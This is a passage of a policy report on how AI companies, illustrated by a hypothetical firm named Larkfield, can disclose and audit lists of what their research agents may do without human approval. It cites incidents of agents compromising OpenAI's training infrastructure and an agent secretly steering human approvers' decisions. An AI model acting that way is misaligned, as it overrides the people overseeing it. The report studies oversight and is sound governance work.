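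For the other metrics, crossing a threshold should usually start an investigation, because a rise in defects or incidents may only mean that staff are looking harder for them. Larkfield could also suspend any plans to loosen defaults if reviewers caught fewer than half of the planted faults. A good result wouldn't automatically loosen them, because the entry's owner would still have to examine the evidence.

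A single serious incident can justify a change before any trend appears. On 20 July 2026, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI temporarily shut down the service that ran its training environments and restored it with much tighter restrictions. It also paused reinforcement learning training for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment.

OpenAI's later restrictions show why a company should recalculate the whole list after tightening one entry. On 7 August, OpenAI confined its Astra model to more secure research environments because of early evidence that it might have critical hacking abilities. Over the following week, in the training work that OpenAI analysed, the computing power allocated to Astra-class models fell by 59.2%, but increases for other models offset about 85% of the decline. Similarly, if Larkfield made large training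 runs harder to approve, researchers could switch to runs just under 100 GPU-hours, which need no review. The review workload would then fall even though the agents were training as much as before.

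## Decide who outside the organisation sees the list

Larkfield can use the list to manage its agents without showing it to anyone outside the company. But customers may want to know whether a person checks the code they depend on, and a government may want to know whether agents can start large training runs by themselves. Larkfield has to decide how much of the list to show each of them.

### What a detailed list gives away

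An attacker who read Larkfield's whole list would learn that small training runs need no review and that the release manager on duty can approve a deployment alone. The log of exceptions would be even more useful to an attacker, because it shows which checks a team's agent can skip this week. For this reason, Chan and colleagues consider high-level summaries less sensitive.

Secrecy matters less where the controls are strong. Saltzer and Schroeder's design principles say that a system's protection shouldn't depend on keeping its design secret. Larkfield's scheduler refuses a large run without two approvals, whether or not an attacker knows the rule. Publishing an entry does more harm when no technical control enforces it, or when staff check only a small sample of the actions it covers. Larkfield should strengthen those entries where it can and keep the details private where it can't.

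A summary reveals less than the full list, but outsiders can't easily check it. Suppose Larkfield had announced that its agents couldn't change production code on their own. That would have been wrong for most merges during the internal tools team's one-month exception, but whoever wrote the announcement might have believed it, because the default review level was still "one human".

A better summary contains details that someone could prove wrong. Larkfield could state that on 1 December a person had to approve every production merge, apart from the 3% covered by temporary exceptions. It could add that agents were allowed to start training runs of less than 100 GPU-hours without review and that no agent was allowed to change permissions. An auditor could test every part of this summary, even though it leaves out what would help an attacker most, such as which team has the exceptions and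 which software enforces the rules.

Larkfield could also publish a fingerprint of the full list, like the one that ties an approval to an exact release. The fingerprint would reveal almost nothing about the entries. But if the company later showed an auditor a list with a different fingerprint, the auditor would know someone had changed it.

### Four audiences

The table suggests what Larkfield could give to each audience.

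| Audience | What it could receive | What it could check | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| The public | A dated summary with thresholds and the share of actions under exceptions | Whether the summary fits earlier ones and known incidents | Attackers can read it too |
| Auditors | The full list, the exceptions, the settings and the logs, viewed on Larkfield's own systems | Whether practice follows the list | The company may limit their access |
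| Government | Full entries for the most serious actions, in confidence, with the auditor's findings | How companies differ, and who can stop an action in an emergency | A leak could expose several companies at once |
| Other companies | Totals across the industry | Whether their own rules are unusually loose | Totals from a small group can reveal individual answers |

Some companies already give different readers different versions of a document. In the public version of its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), which assesses the Claude Mythos Preview model, Anthropic blacked out text that might help people misuse AI, as well as commercially sensitive text whose publication wouldn't bring enough public benefit. Its technical staff and some outside reviewers can read the full version, and Anthropic asks the reviewers whether the redactions are appropriate. Larkfield should also ask outside reviewers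 to check its redactions, because a company could otherwise remove an embarrassing entry and call it a security risk.

Chan and colleagues recommend confidential reporting to governments, possibly as industry-wide totals. They name four promising metrics: AI use in high-stakes decisions, subversion incidents, the distribution of computing power, and the share of spending that goes to computing. They recommend permission lists to companies but don't include them among these metrics, probably because a list is mostly text, which officials can't add up across companies as they can incidents.

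Sharing only totals would also do little to hide individual answers, because the industry has so few leading companies. If five companies report whether a person must approve large training runs and four say yes, the company that said no can work out how all its rivals answered. If all five say yes, anyone who sees the total knows every company's answer. The total would also mean little unless the companies agreed on what counts as a large run.

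### What the leading developers have disclosed

No leading developer appears to have published a full permission list. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) examines what AI companies disclose about handing their research over to agents. The report, from Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, concludes that even the major decisions companies commit to keeping in human hands are unclear. A list of those decisions would be far shorter than a permission list. Developers mostly publish figures on how much agents do, along with a few rules about what agents may do.

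Anthropic's April document contains one of the clearest rules. Staff use Mythos Preview extensively as an autonomous agent, but the model has no permission to manage access controls. On Larkfield's list, this would be the entry that prohibits agents from changing permissions. Anthropic adds that the model still has the opportunity to take most of the harmful actions the document considers, so limited access alone can't rule any of them out. The company's February risk report is less specific and describes how staff use an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, with and without human operators.

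According to Anthropic's August usage figures, Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from 1% or less in early 2026. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) describes this as work that AI completes autonomously with only high-level human supervision. But in the definition that Bodkin and colleagues quote, a person also corrects the AI's course and approves what it produces. The work counted in the 26% therefore has human approval, but the figure doesn't show whether Anthropic requires that approval or how closely anyone checks the work.

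Pistillo and colleagues calculate that people at Anthropic review at most about 0.0001% of agent activity on its most-used internal platform. Automated monitors there flag about 100,000 transcripts a week, or one to two in every thousand, which implies a total of 50 to 100 million. People read about 50 of the flagged transcripts. The percentage is easy to misread because it counts only safety reviews that follow a monitor's flag. It leaves out engineers' reviews of agents' code before merging, so it doesn't show what share of merges a person approved.

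Anthropic may soon have more rules to disclose. In a November stock-market filing, it said it was considering whether to require human review and approval of certain decisions as agents take on more research, but it didn't say which ones.

OpenAI came close to stating a rule in its September account of research acceleration, which said that people still set research priorities, judge which results to pursue, and decide whether to scale, pause or deploy systems. The word "still" suggests that this describes current practice, which OpenAI could change without breaking a promise. OpenAI also found that high-level planning made up a minimal fraction of its agents' output, which is consistent with the statement. The rest of the account is mostly about usage. In mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation used 3.1 workdays of agent effort for each human workday, rising to 5.7 by November, according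 to Pistillo and colleagues. OpenAI's published Codex settings are closer to part of a permission list, but they cover only one tool.

Google DeepMind reported in October that about 88% of its code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). This is also a usage figure, so outsiders can't tell from it whether a person approved the other 12% without contributing or nobody looked at them. In November, the company's research chief said that agents now control part of its computing budget and decide which experiments to run for the next Gemini model. Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind Just Handed AI Agents the Keys to Its Own Compute*, notes that the company hasn't disclosed how large that part is. Outsiders therefore know the permission but not its limit, as they would if Larkfield announced that its agents may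 start training runs but left out the 100 GPU-hour limit.

The table shows what each company would have to add to turn its statement into a useful entry.

| Disclosure | Type | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview can't manage access controls | Rule | Whether it applies to other models |
| Claude leads 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development | Usage figure | Which work it may lead, and who must approve the result |
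| People at OpenAI decide whether to scale, pause or deploy | Current practice | Which people decide, and whether the company could hand the decision to an agent |
| OpenAI's researchers use 5.7 agent workdays per human workday | Usage figure | What agents may do in that time without review |
| 88% of Google DeepMind's code changes need a person's involvement | Usage figure | Which changes may go ahead without anyone |
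| Agents control part of Google DeepMind's computing budget | Permission | The size of the budget, and who can take it back |

### What the laws require

Rules that apply only when a company releases a model cover little of the company's internal use of AI agents, because companies use their newest models themselves before releasing them. Bodkin and colleagues point out that some recent serious incidents involved models that weren't publicly available.

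California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers internal use. Chan and colleagues quote its requirement that large developers describe how they assess and manage catastrophic risk from using their own models, including the risk of a model "circumventing oversight mechanisms". A company could probably meet this requirement by describing its general approach without listing any specific actions. Anthropic says it deals with the law's specific requirements in separate compliance documents, so its risk reports aren't meant to show everything it does to comply.

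From 1 January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large AI developers, beginning in 2028. Companies that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI commit to sharing safety and security reports on their models with the EU's AI Office.

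None of these provisions requires a permission list, but a list could serve as evidence under each of them.

| Law or code | Relevant requirement | How a permission list could help |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Describe how the company manages risks from internal use | It shows which actions agents can take without review |
| New York's RAISE Act | Report critical safety incidents within 72 hours | It shows whether the agent was allowed to take the action, and who should have approved it |
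| Illinois's SB 315 | Annual independent audits from 2028 | It gives auditors specific rules to test |
| EU code of practice | Share safety and security reports with the AI Office | It supports what a report says about human oversight |

The list would be especially useful after an incident in New York, where the company would have three days to report it. A dated entry would show within minutes whether an agent broke a rule or the company had no rule. It could also prove that the company had allowed the action, which may concern its lawyers.

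Pistillo and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about the laws more broadly. Existing and proposed rules recognise that powerful AI systems could cause catastrophes, but they mostly don't require companies to disclose what they have handed over to agents. In November 2026, a California state agency recommended that the state require companies to report how automated their research is, much as Anthropic already does voluntarily. These reports would contain usage figures but wouldn't show what agents are allowed to do.

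### How an auditor could check a list

An auditor who only reads the list can confirm little more than that it exists. Brundage and colleagues (2026) define four levels of assurance for audits of AI companies, from AAL-1, which gives limited assurance, to AAL-4, which gives very high assurance. From AAL-2 upwards, auditors need deep access to the company's processes and systems for at least several months, according to Bodkin and colleagues. They also need the authority to interview staff about how the processes work in practice. An audit of a permission list needs about that much access. It could follow these steps:

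1. The auditor takes a copy of the list and its exceptions on a date the company didn't know in advance.
2. The auditor, not the company, chooses which entries to test and includes all the most serious ones.
3. The auditor repeats the company's own tests for excess access and skipped reviews, taking the records directly from the systems involved.
4. The auditor interviews approvers separately about specific actions they approved.
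5. The auditor reports which entries passed, which failed, and which the company didn't allow anyone to test.

A script like the one at Bashi AI could check every merge in a quarter for an approval. The auditor could then use the interviews to find out whether people looked closely before approving, which the records can't show.

Planted faults test that more directly. Pistillo and colleagues recommend them for major decisions as well as for code, and point to similar tests in other fields. US airport security staff see images of fictitious weapons on their X-ray screens, and medical laboratories have to process samples whose correct results they don't know. Such tests probably make reviewers look better than they are, because people take more care when they suspect a test.

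There is some evidence that approvers need testing. In an Anthropic trial, people making research decisions chose the option their AI agent had secretly been told to favour 86% of the time. That figure alone doesn't show how often they would have chosen it without the agent. Apollo has planted failures to test Anthropic's and OpenAI's automated reviewers, but nobody appears to have published a comparable test of the people who act as the last check.

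Where an entry relies on a person stepping in, the auditor should also measure how long that takes. In one incident at OpenAI, a monitor flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the run wasn't stopped for another two and a half hours. The entry "a person reviews every alert" would have been accurate in this case but would not have shown the delay.

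METR, an outside evaluator, has already carried out pilot risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. From August to October 2026, according to the information site Globaia, it studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, using internal data, results for unreleased models and staff interviews. An auditor of a permission list would need similar access.

METR's study also shows how a company can limit an audit. Pistillo and colleagues call it the most extensive independent assessment so far, but note that most of the decisive evidence was blacked out in the published version. METR had also planned to verify how much computing power Anthropic devoted to safety, but that check was dropped partway through. There may have been good reasons for both, but readers can't judge a list from an audit that leaves out the hardest questions. The contract should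 therefore require the auditor to report any test that the company cancels.

Existing certificates are a poor substitute for an outside audit of the list. Anthropic and OpenAI hold certificates under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI. Bodkin and colleagues explain that these audits check whether management processes exist. A certificate might show that Larkfield has a procedure for updating its list, but not that its agents follow the list. Another standard, AEF-1, sets conditions for an outside evaluator's independence and access. It doesn't require access to a company's development process, its code or the people who build its systems, all of which an auditor would need to check a permission list.

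### Whether governments should require companies to report

The main argument for requiring disclosure by law is that voluntary disclosure leaves gaps where the information matters most. Companies choose what to measure and when to publish the results, so outsiders can't compare Anthropic's 26% with OpenAI's 5.7 workdays or Google DeepMind's 88%. A company can also stop publishing a figure that starts to look bad.

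Competition makes the problem with voluntary disclosure worse. Anthropic found that its Claude sessions spent about 80% of their time waiting for human input, so a company that removes some approvals can work faster than a rival that keeps them, and neither has to tell anyone. If both had to report their approval rules, a government could at least see the rules loosening.

Governments may also need the information in an emergency. Some bills in the US Congress would let officials order a company to shut down a dangerous system. Such an order might not work if officials assumed that only staff could start training runs, when in fact agents could start them too. OpenAI supports requiring companies to publicly track how close they are to AI that improves itself, although it doesn't mention permission lists.

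Security is the strongest objection to giving a government office every developer's full list. The office would be an attractive target, and a single leak would show attackers the weakest check at each company. Officials could reduce the danger by reading detailed entries on the companies' own systems and keeping only their conclusions.

The staff time required is a weaker objection. If a large developer had 500 entries and spent two hours on each one every quarter, it would need 4,000 hours a year, or about two full-time employees. The company should do most of that work anyway to keep the list accurate. Small companies would find it harder, but a law can exempt them with a revenue threshold, as New York's does.

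A legal requirement could also make the lists worse. If regulators punish companies for breaking their own rules, lawyers will prefer vague rules. Nobody can prove that a company broke the rule "agents work under appropriate human oversight", but Larkfield could break the rule "one person approves every merge" 600 times a week. Chan and colleagues warn that companies may also play down how much they have automated because they fear government intervention.

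A standard form would prevent the vaguest answers by requiring a named action, a review level, the approver's role and the share of actions under exceptions. Regulators could also punish companies for false entries but not for permissive ones. But a cautious company might then report looser rules than it has. If Larkfield reported "no review" for merges, a missed approval could never make the entry false, and the government would overestimate how much Larkfield's agents do alone. An auditor who compared the entry with the merge records would notice the mismatch.

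These objections are much stronger against reporting a full list than a short one. Pistillo and colleagues propose that companies disclose which major decisions they reserve for people, how they make sure those people use their own judgement, and any case where an agent made one of those decisions anyway. These decisions include approving a costly training run, deploying a model inside or outside the company, weakening the oversight of agents, and pausing development because of a risk. They want CAISSI, a US government standards centre, to develop the reporting standard, and outsiders to check what companies report. Apollo might gain from such a requirement because it already tests AI systems for developers, but that doesn't make the proposal wrong.

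A list like this would help attackers little, because most would already assume that a person approves the release of a new model. It could also reveal gaps. Larkfield's eight entries cover releasing a model outside the company but not deploying one to its own staff, so an official could ask who decides on internal deployment.
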